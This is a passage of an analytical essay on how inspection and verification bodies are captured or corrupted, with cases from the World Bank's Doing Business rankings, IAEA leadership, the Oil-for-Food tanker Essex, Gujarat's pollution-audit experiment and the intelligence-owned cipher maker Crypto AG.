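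Azerbaijan's case was different because its score went down. Djankov suspected its government of influencing the private experts who supplied the data, and he ordered the team to leave out three reforms, although the team's own check had confirmed most of the country's reforms. Several employees thought he bore Azerbaijan a grudge. He told the investigators that his decision had been correct. If his suspicion was right, the government had captured the Bank's sources before the data reached the Bank, which is a danger for any inspectorate that relies on local informants. But he overruled the staff who had checked the reforms, and no written procedure prevented him from doing so.

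Staff went along with the changes partly from fear. Some worked on short contracts and could have lost the right to stay in the United States if they lost their jobs. Djankov had told a meeting that he had contacts in the Bank's ethics office and would find out if anyone complained. Team members took their concerns to the department's managers only after he had left. Staff remained legally independent of governments throughout, but this did not protect them from their own superiors.

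Machen and colleagues did not accuse China of anything improper, since governments often lobbied about their rankings. They also found no order from Kim to falsify data, and Kim said his staff might have mistaken his interest in the ranking for an instruction to improve it. If their account is right, this was capture through dependence rather than coercion, because the Bank needed China's goodwill and its managers decided for themselves how to keep it.

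### Georgieva's denial and the IMF's decision

When the investigation appeared in September 2021, Georgieva was managing director of the International Monetary Fund. In a statement published by the IMF (2021), she said, "I disagree fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role in the 2018 report. She also denied asking Djankov to get involved. Djankov denied helping to revise the 2018 report and said he had been in London for most of the period. Machen and colleagues preferred the accounts of the research and *Doing Business* managers, because emails and the Bank's door records indicated that Djankov had worked on the report in Washington.

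The IMF's 24-member Executive Board met eight times on the matter and heard both Georgieva and the law firm. On 11 October it concluded that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role and expressed full confidence in her, according to the text carried by MercoPress (2021). The board required conclusive proof before it would act against her, but did not find that the investigators were wrong. The evidence about her instructions rested partly on other managers' memories and inferences from her conduct.

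Here, too, governments were deciding about an official whose work affected them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank’s Doing Business Report*, the United States and Japan reportedly wanted Georgieva out, while France, Germany, Italy, Britain, China and Russia supported her. China's support may look suspect because she allegedly did China a favour, but four large European shareholders took the same side. The IMF's board gave her a second term in 2024.

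Georgieva received much of what the tribunal had said Bustani should have had, including detailed allegations and a chance to answer them before any decision. Governments, rather than an independent body, still decided her case, and the conduct at issue had taken place at a different institution. Even so, she was treated more fairly than Bustani, whom the OPCW's members dismissed without an investigation.

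### What replaced the rankings

The World Bank (2021) ended *Doing Business* on 16 September 2021, the day it released the investigation. Machen and colleagues had recommended written procedures, regular audits by someone outside the team, and keeping draft rankings within the team until they were final. The last of these would have mattered a great deal in 2017, because Kim's aides would not have seen the draft rank and so could not have objected to it.

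The successor, *Business Ready* (B-READY), first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It gives separate scores for regulation, public services and how efficiently things work in practice, with no single overall ranking. The Bank published its methods in advance and releases the detailed data and the tools to recalculate the scores. It also surveys companies directly, so the scores depend less on the judgement of a few experts.

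Publishing the data makes it easier to catch an arithmetical change or an unexplained departure from the method. It would help less with a change like the one to China's credit score, where the team replaced one defensible reading of a law with another. Catching that kind of change requires a record of who altered each figure, when and why, and someone outside the chain of command must be able to inspect it. Dropping the overall rank probably helps more, because a government gains less from a small improvement in one score when there is no single number for the press to report. Arms inspectors cannot easily drop their overall finding, because governments need to know whether a state is complying.

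### The cable about Amano

The head of a secretariat may depend on governments even when nobody threatens them. An OPCW Director-General can serve two four-year terms and needs governments' support for the second. The IAEA Statute does not limit the number of terms, so the IAEA's Director General always has another election to think about. Dependence can begin before the first term, because candidates must promise governments something to win.

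Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat, won the IAEA post in July 2009 after several close ballots, with strong American support. That October, before he took office, he met the American ambassador in Vienna. According to a cable about the meeting, made public through WikiLeaks in 2010, Amano said he would have to make concessions to developing countries but was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and the handling of Iran's suspected weapons work.

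The cable is evidence that Amano gave one member state a private assurance, which is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the Statute's ban on outside instructions. It is much weaker evidence of how he later acted. The wording is an American diplomat's summary, and diplomats like to report that a new official agrees with them. An incoming head also has reason to reassure the agency's largest contributor. In office, Amano consistently described the agency's work as factual and impartial.

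Amano's record does not settle the question, but his reports after May 2018 are more informative than the earlier ones. In November 2011 the agency published a detailed account of suspected weapons research in Iran, which suited Washington. Its completed assessment of that research in 2015 did too, because President Obama had just concluded a nuclear deal with Iran. Either an obliging official or an honest one might have issued both reports. But after President Trump abandoned the deal in May 2018, Amano kept reporting that Iran was carrying out its commitments, which a Director General who simply followed Washington would not have done. Amano was in his third term by then and may have had less to fear, but these later reports still count against the simplest reading of the cable.

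His predecessor, Mohamed ElBaradei, had contradicted the United States before the Iraq war by reporting no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States opposed a third term for him but accepted it in 2005 after finding too little support among other governments. His case differs from Bustani's partly in timing, since ElBaradei's opponents needed votes only to block a renewal, not to remove him during his term. It also suggests that a powerful member's open opposition does not always decide the outcome.

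### Running for Secretary-General while leading the IAEA

The head of a secretariat may also hope for a job outside the organisation. Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, has been Argentina's nominee for UN Secretary-General while leading the IAEA. Each candidate needs a government's nomination and must disclose their campaign funding, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. The letter that opened the race asked candidates already working in the UN system to consider suspending that work to avoid a conflict of interest, but Grossi remained in his post.

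A candidate needs nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes to win its recommendation, with no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. These five governments also sit on the IAEA's Board, which receives Grossi's reports on Iran and on the nuclear plants affected by the war in Ukraine. He has therefore been reporting on matters of great importance to them while asking each of them to support his candidacy.

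It is much harder to say which way the candidacy would push him. The United States, Britain and France have pressed for censure of Iran, while Russia and China have generally opposed it. A report slanted towards one group would endanger his support in the other. If the candidacy affected his work at all, it would more likely make him cautious, leading him to soften a phrase or wait until after a vote. Iran already accuses him of preparing the way for Israel's attack and can use the candidacy to support its complaint, but that does not make any particular finding false. Evidence of bias would have to be something like a draft he weakened against his inspectors' advice, or a change in how the agency treated similar facts once the race began.

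The polls so far do not suggest that he has won over the permanent members. In the seventh informal ballot, on 30 October 2026, he came second with nine votes of encouragement and four against, according to leaked results reported in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). In the tenth, on 30 November, he had seven votes in favour and eight against, including three from permanent members. The Council does not disclose how each country votes, so nobody can link the result to what he has reported.

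ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports that the Council had not agreed on anyone as of 4 December. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with eleven votes to four, but two permanent members opposed her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had only eight votes in favour, but only one permanent member opposed her. António Guterres leaves office on 31 December, and diplomats were discussing a caretaker. If Grossi loses, he will spend the remaining year of his IAEA term reporting to a Board that includes the governments that turned him down.

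## Bribery and who pays the inspector: an Iraqi oil tanker and an experiment in Gujarat

A government that wants a single false measurement can bribe the inspector who takes it instead of pressuring a whole secretariat. Investigators concluded that Iraq did this in 2001 on an oil-loading platform in the Persian Gulf, while it was keeping UNMOVIC's weapons inspectors out of the country.

Iraq was then selling oil through the UN Oil-for-Food Programme. Buyers paid into an account that the UN controlled, and Iraq could use the money for food, medicine and other approved goods. Oil sold outside the programme earned cash that Saddam Hussein's government could spend as it liked, so the UN needed to know how much each tanker carried.

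The United Nations hired Saybolt, a Dutch inspection firm, to check how much oil Iraq was exporting. At Ceyhan, the Turkish port that handled Iraq's northern oil, Saybolt could read flow meters. The Gulf platform, Mina al-Bakr, had no meters, so inspectors worked out the quantity by measuring the oil on board after loading. They were the only check on quantities there, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Report on Programme Manipulation* (2005). The committee, led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, investigated the programme for the United Nations.

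Saybolt's contract was with the United Nations, which should have made it independent of both Iraq and the oil traders, but there were doubts about this even apart from bribery. The Los Angeles Times' *Volcker Probe Finds ‘Tainted’ Deals in ‘Oil-for-Food’ Program* reported the committee's earlier finding that political considerations had overridden UN rules when the contract was awarded. In his opening statement at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on International Relations' *The United Nations Oil-for-Food Program* (2005), the subcommittee chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, charged that Saybolt had also inspected cargoes for the buyers in the early years. His charge was not a finding, and neither complaint concerns the tanker *Essex*.

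### Two measurements of one tanker

In December 1999 Iraq's state oil marketing company cancelled a contract with Trafigura, a large commodities trader that had already chartered a ship for the oil. The cancellation cost Trafigura more than $690,000, and in January 2001 it asked for a meeting. Two business associates went to Baghdad. One was Jean-Paul Cayre, who ran Ibex, a French oil services company. Iraqi officials first offered cheaper oil as compensation. Later they proposed loading more oil than the United Nations had approved, with 80 per cent of the proceeds going to Iraq and 20 per cent to Ibex.

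According to the committee, the *Essex* loaded its approved 1.8 million barrels in May 2001. Saybolt's team leader, Armando Carlos Oliveira, oversaw the measurement with Trafigura's representative and an Iraqi loading master. Pumping then resumed, and after a second measurement the extra oil got its own bill of lading (a cargo receipt) in the name of a Bahamian company that Trafigura owned. The same thing happened in August.

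| | May 2001 | August 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil the United Nations had approved | 1.8 million barrels | 1.8 million barrels |
| Total on board | 2,027,622 barrels | 2,059,076 barrels |
| Trafigura's payment to Cayre's offshore company for the extra oil | €5.1 million | €6.4 million |
| Iraq's receipts for the extra oil | €4.2 million | €5.2 million |

The extra oil came to about 487,000 barrels. The head of the programme, Benon Sevan, put it at 500,000, according to MEED's *US gets tough on Iraqi sanctions*. An American refiner paid $5.2 million for a quantity almost equal to the first extra load, and at that price the two extra loads were worth about $11 million together. Iraq received nearly €9.4 million, or 82 per cent of what Trafigura paid, close to the agreed split.

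Oliveira's first measurement could have been accurate, because the fraud depended on his silence about what happened next. Checking his arithmetic or instruments would not have exposed it, but comparing his figure with the deliveries might have. The ship was cleared to carry 1.8 million barrels, and two American refiners each received about a million.

### The evidence against the inspector

Iraq's oil minister, Amer Rashid, told the Independent Inquiry Committee that Iraqi officials had won Oliveira over with cash. Iraq also promised him 2 per cent of the proceeds. Rashid's word should be treated with caution because he had taken part in the scheme, but his letters about the payments date from March and April 2002, long before the inquiry began. The committee put the payments at $105,819, of which $86,119 came in September 2001 and the rest in March 2002.

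Saybolt's records show that Oliveira left the platform for Lisbon less than a day after Rashid gave him a letter to ease his exit from Iraq. On 11 March he deposited $5,000 in cash in his bank account there. He said he routinely travelled with such sums, though a colleague told investigators that nobody needed that much cash on the platform. Trafigura's representative said Oliveira wrote the figures on the forms recording the full cargo but refused to sign them. The handwriting looked like Oliveira's, but the committee had too few samples to be sure.

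Oliveira denied taking bribes or having any part in the extra loadings. Trafigura said it was the victim of a scheme between Cayre and Iraq, and that it had relied on an inspector whom Ibex had apparently bribed. In a sworn statement for an English court, Cayre implicated both his own company and Trafigura.

The scheme failed because the ship's captain, Theofanis Chiladakis, reported it to the UN officials who oversaw the oil sales. His letter, which enclosed copies of both sets of bills of lading, reached them on 9 October 2001. Two weeks later the authorities in Curaçao stopped the *Essex* from unloading. Iraq lost nothing, because it had received its money for the second load on 5 October.

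Sevan asked Saybolt to investigate. The firm finished its report within about a week, relied largely on Oliveira's own statements and found no misconduct. Sevan's office adopted the finding, although a UN lawyer warned Sevan that the organisation had to examine the matter itself, including Saybolt's actions. Iraq's ambassador said the state oil company had found nothing to support the captain's allegations. Oliveira kept his post. The March 2002 payment came five months after the captain's letter.

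Saybolt later defended its internal inquiry, which had found no evidence that its employees knew of the extra oil. It said it had suspended Oliveira in February 2005, when new information emerged, and that he had then resigned. Rashid said Saybolt's managers had not known of the arrangement, so the evidence points to one corrupt employee rather than a corrupt firm. But Saybolt had a commercial reason to hope its employee was innocent, and the United Nations should not have left the inquiry to the company. By October 2005 no country had charged anyone over the *Essex*, though Dutch and American investigations were still open.

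### The price of an inspector

A simple condition describes when an inspector gains from a bribe:

b > q(w + f)

Here b is the bribe and q is the chance of detection. If caught, the inspector loses w, the value of the job compared with the next best one, and pays f, the penalty, with any prison term expressed in money. The right-hand side is the lowest bribe worth taking. If v is what the violator gains from the inspector's silence, a deal is possible whenever

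v > q(w + f)

Any bribe between the two amounts leaves both the inspector and the offender better off. The simplest case in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) has no penalty for corruption. The right-hand side is then zero, and every offender an inspector catches pays a bribe instead of the fine.

The value of Oliveira's job is unknown, so it is easier to start from the bribe and work out how large a loss would have outweighed it. Iraq's €9.4 million was worth about $7.9 million at the exchange rate on a Trafigura invoice from that summer.

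| Chance of detection (q) | Loss (w + f) needed to outweigh the $105,819 paid | Loss (w + f) needed to outweigh Iraq's whole gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.1 million | $158 million |
| 10% | $1.1 million | $79 million |
| 50% | $212,000 | $16 million |
| 100% | $105,819 | $7.9 million |

A well-paid inspector with a one-in-two chance of being caught might have refused the sum that Iraq paid Oliveira, but Iraq could have offered more. The cash was 1.3 per cent of Iraq's gain. Adding the promised 2 per cent of Iraq's receipts would have brought the total to only about $264,000, or 3.3 per cent of the gain. A better salary would have raised the bribe Oliveira required, but not to anywhere near the most that Iraq could afford.

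The case also shows that q has to measure the chance that the inspector is punished, which can be small even when the fraud is likely to come out. The captain exposed the extra oil within weeks of the second loading, but Oliveira did not lose his job until more than three years later. In this case the chance was even smaller because Saybolt was investigating its own employee, and because the government paying the bribe could also help him carry the cash across the border.

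### Wages, fines and rewards

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposed paying inspectors enough that they would rather keep their jobs than take a bribe, and monitoring them so that those who take one have a real chance of being fired. In the terms used here, with f at zero, the job must be worth at least b/q more than the alternative. This is expensive when detection is rare, but the paper noted that the employer can recover the cost by charging recruits an entrance fee. Inspectors could also post a bond, which they would forfeit if caught.

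Higher penalties are cheaper but can backfire. In *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, Mookherjee and Png (1995) studied an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution and found that a harsher penalty for corruption may cause pollution to rise. An inspector who expects bribes has a reason to look for violations. If the penalty makes bribes less attractive, the inspector may look less hard, and the factory can pollute with less risk of being caught. Mookherjee and Png still concluded that society should wipe out bribery, because it is an inefficient way to motivate inspectors, and encourage effort in some other way.

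That conclusion assumes that fines can be as large as necessary. Polinsky and Shavell instead cap them at what the offender owns, which is more realistic for an inspector of ordinary means. They also consider rewarding inspectors for each violation they report. A large enough reward removes any incentive to accept a bribe, but it encourages inspectors to accuse innocent people, or to threaten to accuse them unless they pay.

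Both kinds of corruption weaken deterrence. In their model, people break a rule only if they gain more than

(1 − θ)pλF

where F is the fine, p is the chance that an inspector catches an offender, and λ is the share of the fine that an inspector can extract as a bribe. An innocent person's risk of being framed is θ times p. In their numerical example the fine is $10,000 and p is 0.11, so without corruption any violation worth less than $1,100 is deterred. With λ at 0.7 and θ at 0.3, the threshold falls to $539. Offenders pay less than the fine, and obeying the rule no longer guarantees safety from paying.

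The same condition applies when a rival wants to buy a false accusation from an arms inspector, where v is the accusation's value to the rival. Paying the inspector a bonus for every violation found would reduce the bribe the rival needs to offer, since the inspector would collect from both the rival and the employer.

### When the gain is a national advantage

Iraq gained only money from the *Essex*, and a modest sum for a state, whereas a government hiding a weapons programme may expect to gain a military lead or protection from attack. If an inspector stands to lose $5 million in pay, pension and fines, and has an even chance of being caught, the lowest acceptable bribe is $2.5 million, a small fraction of the price of one modern fighter aircraft. Even certain detection would raise it only to $5 million. Because the probability of detection, q, cannot exceed one and no inspector has a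 billion dollars to lose, no salary or fine can raise the lowest acceptable bribe above what such a state would pay.

The state can also lower the right-hand side. It may offer the inspector a new home beyond the reach of the courts, which reduces f, or a pension that replaces w. It controls the site and much of the evidence, which helps it keep q low.

Good pay and penalties are still worthwhile, because they stop petty corruption and force a state to pay larger bribes, which are harder to hide. The condition also leaves out conscience. Some people will refuse any sum, and a government cannot always tell who they are before asking. If each person it approaches has a 10 per cent chance of refusing and reporting the offer, a scheme that needs one person's silence works 90 per cent of the time, and one that needs five people's silence works about 59 per cent of the time. At Mina al-Bakr the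 United Nations had relied on a single team, and a captain outside that team disclosed the scheme.

Adding witnesses helps only if they do not all depend on the same party for their pay. If the inspected party chooses and pays every inspector, it may not need to bribe any of them.

### Auditors whom the polluters hired

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit in three seasons of the year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

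The court had foreseen the conflict of interest, so it required audit teams to be recertified every two years, limited them to 15 plants a year, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running. The regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report. These safeguards did not work well, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. The plants had asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the regulator did not act on them.

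Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. This gap also suggests that some auditors were inventing readings rather than taking them.

The bribery condition needs another term to describe this market. Let h be the future business that an auditor loses by giving a client a bad report. The auditor gains from misreporting if

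b + h > q(w + f)

When the client can hire someone more lenient next year, h alone may exceed the right-hand side, even if b is zero. The ordinary fee is then enough, and there is no secret payment for an investigator to find. This is capture through dependence, and it can affect an auditor who would never accept a bribe.

### The trial in Ahmedabad and Surat

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 to the new rules and left 240 under the old ones.

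| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Researchers assigned auditors at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None as a routine check on auditors | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy, second year only | None | 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 52,500 for the most accurate half |

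The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. They did not compete with the auditors for work, because the rules reserved them for a different class of plant. The bonus depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges', so an auditor could not earn it just by reporting more violations. This avoids the incentive to frame the innocent that worried Polinsky and Shavell.

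Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This made it possible to compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported. Auditors who were adjusting real measurements would have had no reason to make a clean plant look worse, so this suggests that many wrote down a passing number without measuring.

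Across all pollutants, 56 per cent of readings were truly within the limits, and auditors falsely reported another 29 per cent as compliant. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent, but readings still clustered below the limits more than they should have.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they too reported more violations at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. Their reporting changed with who had hired them and who might check them. Neither the selection of better auditors nor a general rise in income can explain the difference, since these were the same firms and they would have had the extra money wherever they worked.

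About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Water pollution accounted for most of the fall, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also affected this average. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

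The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator used its harshest measures, a closure warning or cutting off the electricity, in more than 70 per cent of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit. It rarely used them against plants slightly over the limit, which could expect a letter and mostly did not clean up.

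### What one package cannot show

The trial compared the whole package with the old system, so it cannot establish how much each change contributed. The sample was too small to test the changes separately, and some would probably be useless alone. If plants still chose their auditors, they could pick a lenient one even at a fixed fee. Auditors who were paid more but faced no repeat measurements could keep the extra money and go on inventing figures.

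Two findings give clues about the effects of individual elements. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when bonuses for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonuses helped, provided nothing else changed then. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, apparently because they realised someone might check them there too.

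Generous pay alone is a poor explanation. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old average. An auditor who had been inventing readings could easily have earned less from an honest audit than from a false one. Any gain in w must have come mainly from the prospect of future work and bonuses.

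The trial lasted two years, which may have been too short for new forms of collusion to develop, such as between auditors and the colleges, or between plants and both. The researchers tentatively put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300.

Gujarat's regulator revised its rules in 2015 to assign auditors at random. A related trial by the same researchers, published in 2018, added randomly chosen visits to the regulator's own inspections, but compliance improved only slightly. Officials using their own judgement had been better at finding the worst polluters than random selection was. Inspectorates can apply both results by choosing the inspector at random and letting experts decide which site to visit.

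### From factories to states

The Gujarat result supports barring inspected parties from choosing or paying their inspectors, but the *Essex* shows that this is not enough, since the United Nations, not Iraq, had hired Saybolt. Mina al-Bakr had no one from another organisation to remeasure some tankers without warning.

Random assignment is also harder between states. A factory in the trial had to accept the auditor it was assigned, but a state that can reject inspectors, as Iran has done with the IAEA, can keep rejecting them until it gets one it likes. The state then has part of the power that Gujarat's plants had under the old system. Any scheme to assign AI inspectors at random would have the same problem.

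Repeat measurement faces a practical limit as well. A factory's chimney is still there ten days later, but a state may have moved the evidence or may refuse to admit the second team. If the second team does get in, its value depends on what happens after it finds a violation. Let r be the chance of an honest repeat measurement and L the violator's loss if it exposes the violation. Bribing the first inspector is then worthwhile only if

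(1 − r)v − rL > q(w + f)

With Gujarat's 20 per cent rate of repeat measurements, the left-hand side reaches zero when L is four times v. With a 50 per cent rate, L need only equal v. Unlike a fine on an inspector, this loss can be as large as the gain, because it falls on the cheating state. It can include sanctions, a rival's rearmament or the end of the agreement. It also lowers the amount that is worth paying, even for a rich state. But L is large only if other governments act on the finding.

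In February 2003, fourteen supertankers took on nearly seven million barrels of smuggled oil at an Iraqi port in the Gulf, about fourteen times the extra oil on the *Essex*. Congressman Adam Schiff told the House Committee on International Relations that Saybolt had emailed the headquarters of the American-led naval force and named one of the ships. The headquarters acknowledged the message, but the force let the tankers leave. Schiff believed it did so because the oil was going to Jordan, a friendly country. Rohrabacher agreed that Washington had allowed Jordan and Turkey to receive oil in breach of the embargo, and said he intended to ask the officials responsible why.

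## Crypto AG: a Swiss manufacturer secretly owned by two intelligence services

A government can capture a manufacturer instead of bribing an inspector. The best-documented case is Crypto AG, a private company in the Swiss canton of Zug. For decades it sold many governments cipher machines, which scramble messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), secretly owned the company.

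Crypto AG made cipher machines rather than verification equipment, but its customers trusted it much as rival states might trust a neutral maker of sensors or seals. Few customers could design a good cipher machine, and buying one from a superpower meant trusting that superpower. Crypto AG was Swiss and appeared to be privately owned and unaligned.

Much of the evidence comes from the owners' files, which reporters from Germany, Switzerland and the United States obtained and described in February 2020. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, describes them as a 96-page CIA history and an oral history compiled by German intelligence officers. The Swiss parliament's control delegation for the intelligence services (GPDel) then investigated. In its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), it accepted the CIA history as authentic but found that some details about Switzerland were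 wrong. The figures on how much the operation produced come from the services themselves, which had reason to make it look successful.

### From a handshake to a purchase

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish engineer, sold the US Army the design of a field cipher machine, and its American manufacturer built 140,000 of them during the Second World War. Hagelin became rich and befriended William Friedman, one of the army's leading codebreakers. After the war the Americans could read the messages of most countries that used Hagelin's machines, and they feared that his new model, the CX-52, would end this.

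According to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a history by two specialists who advised the reporters on technical matters, Friedman proposed in 1950 paying Hagelin $700,000 to sell only machines that the Americans could break, while the CIA controlled sales of the CX-52. Officials in Washington rejected the plan because they did not trust Hagelin. Hagelin went home and acted as if he had a deal anyway, sending Friedman details of his customers and a prototype of the new machine.

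He cooperated out of friendship and the hope of money, but also because the Americans could hurt his business. They had large stocks of surplus wartime machines, and sales of these had already damaged it. They could threaten to release more if he stopped cooperating, so the relationship involved some coercion well before anyone bought the company.

Hagelin opened Crypto AG in 1952, having moved to Switzerland to escape Swedish taxes and export restrictions. In 1960 he and the CIA put their understanding in writing. He received $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant. In return he agreed to limit sales to an approved list of machines, except in NATO countries, Sweden and Switzerland, where he could sell anything. The CIA later paid for sales efforts in unprofitable countries where the NSA wanted breakable machines in use. The two agencies also agreed to rewrite the instruction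 manuals so that different customers would get different guidance on using a machine securely.

Until the mid-1960s, the Americans mainly kept good machines away from certain countries. When Crypto AG turned to electronics, in which its engineers had little experience, the NSA designed the part that scrambled messages. The agency could then build a weakness into new machines before anyone ordered them.

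In 1967 the French and German services offered to buy the company, and Hagelin told the CIA. After long hesitation the Americans joined the Germans and shut out the French. The American and German services bought the company in June 1970 for 25 million Swiss francs. According to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020), they signed the agreement between them in Munich.

| Period | Owner | What the intelligence services controlled |
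|---|---|---|
| 1951–1960 | Hagelin | By unwritten understanding, which countries could buy the strongest machines |
| 1960–1970 | Hagelin, under a CIA licence | The list of permitted sales and, from 1965, some of the designs |
| 1970–1994 | CIA and BND, half each | Designs, senior appointments and sales policy |
| 1994–2018 | CIA alone | The same |

### How a machine can look strong and be weak

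Many electronic cipher machines of the time used shift registers. A shift register is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step the machine puts out the bit at one end, moves the others along and fills the gap with the sum of certain cells, counting 1 + 1 as 0. It then adds this stream of bits to the message to hide it. For a simple register of 16 cells, the rule is

s(t + 16) = c₀s(t) + c₁s(t + 1) + … + c₁₅s(t + 15)  (mod 2)

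Here s(t) is the bit produced at step t, and each c is 1 if the machine uses that cell in the sum and 0 if it does not. With well-chosen cells, the stream repeats only after 65,535 steps and contains almost as many zeros as ones, so a customer who tested it for randomness would probably be satisfied. But an eavesdropper who can guess four typed characters of the message knows 32 bits of the stream. Those bits give 16 equations for the 16 unknown values of c, and solving them reveals the rest of the stream.

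Crypto AG's products were more complicated than this, but they too relied on the fact that a stream can look random and still be easy to predict. Peter Jenks of the NSA worked out how to build a register whose output looked random but which the agency could break. According to Crypto Museum, only one product, a voice encryptor, hid the key in its transmissions. In the others, the weakness reduced the computing power needed to break the cipher for someone who knew about it.

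The two services used companies to hide where the designs came from. The BND's cipher office worked through an advisory group from the German company Siemens. The NSA's experts posed as consultants from a cover firm, Intercom Associates, or passed their designs to Motorola, which built them into products for Crypto AG.

*Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, gives the number of customer countries as more than sixty, while press accounts of the leaked files give more than 120 over the life of the company. Not all of them received weakened machines, and one estimate is that the operation affected about a hundred states. Sweden, Switzerland and, at first, every NATO member could buy sound machines, but the NSA gradually removed Italy, Spain, Greece, Turkey and others from the list of countries allowed to buy them, over the BND's objections to spying on allies. Crypto Museum's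 list of targets also includes the United Nations, so a captured supplier can threaten an international secretariat as well as a government.

By 1977 the NSA was reading about 57 per cent of the coded messages it intercepted, and it estimated that without Crypto AG the figure would have been 29 per cent or less. In 1988 it decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, 80 to 90 per cent of Iran's traffic. According to the leaked files, the operation accounted for more than 40 per cent of the NSA's machine decryption at times, and for about 90 per cent of the BND's diplomatic reports.

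### Hidden owners and honest engineers

The owners hid behind several intermediaries, most of whom could have told the truth without revealing who the owners were. A Liechtenstein holding company owned Crypto AG, and whoever held a particular document owned the holding company. A Liechtenstein law firm knew only that a German trust company was behind the purchase. The trust company believed it was acting for a German federal property office, which handed the document to the BND. The BND then gave half the shares to the CIA under a separate memorandum. If an investigator got too close, Siemens could pose as the owner, which would have been credible because its engineers already advised Crypto AG.

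The chief executives and a few others at the firm knew about the operation. Most of the engineers did not, and their good work repeatedly interfered with it. In 1979 Jürg Spörndli discovered that anyone who knew 100 characters of a message could break the HC-500 series, of which the company had sold more than 1,700. Mengia Caflisch designed a machine that the NSA could not break. The agency found out too late to stop the first fifty, but accepted their sale because the buyers were banks.

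Peter Frutiger, the head of research, repaired a voice encryptor for Syria, and Crypto Museum reports that the chief executive dismissed him for it in 1977. Frutiger said in 2020 that he had known about the operation and had resigned for reasons of conscience. The owners later recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor whose reputation helped him replace his colleagues' designs with weaker ones and reassure customers.

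The honest majority of employees probably made the deception more convincing. A salesman who believed in his product had nothing to hide under questioning, and a customer who got to know the engineers would have seen that they were trying to build secure machines.

### Why customers kept buying

Italy and Egypt found a weakness in an early electronic model by 1976, and the Argentine navy found the flaw in the HC-500 in 1979. Each time, the company apologised and supplied a new version that fixed the weakness the customer had found but left the machine open to attack by the NSA. The customer could check that the old attack no longer worked but had no way of knowing about the NSA's.

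After Argentina lost the Falklands War in 1982, it concluded that British and American intelligence had read its messages. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an older voice scrambler, insisting that the HC-500 was secure. The Argentines accepted this and kept buying from Crypto AG.

Customers who considered leaving had few good alternatives. Egypt eventually switched to an Austrian supplier, Mils Electronic, which Western services also controlled to some extent. When Chile threatened to buy from the American firm Datotek, Widman told it that Datotek would not get an export licence, knowing that the NSA would back him up. Another Swiss company, Gretag, made machines that the services could not break, so Crypto AG cut its prices to keep customers away from it. A BND officer later described targeted smear campaigns against Gretag's products. Argentina had another reason to stay, because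 it wanted to use the flaw it had found against its neighbours. It asked the company not to tell them about it.

The most serious warning came from Iran, which had remained a loyal customer despite years of rumours. In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of the company's leading salesmen, in Tehran and held him for about nine months. Bühler knew nothing of the operation. Many accounts link the arrest to Iranian suspicions about the machines. Crypto Museum disputes this, reporting that Iran accused him of spying, bribery and breaking its alcohol laws but never mentioned rigged equipment. The CIA thought Iran wanted to exchange him for an Iranian whom Switzerland had arrested.

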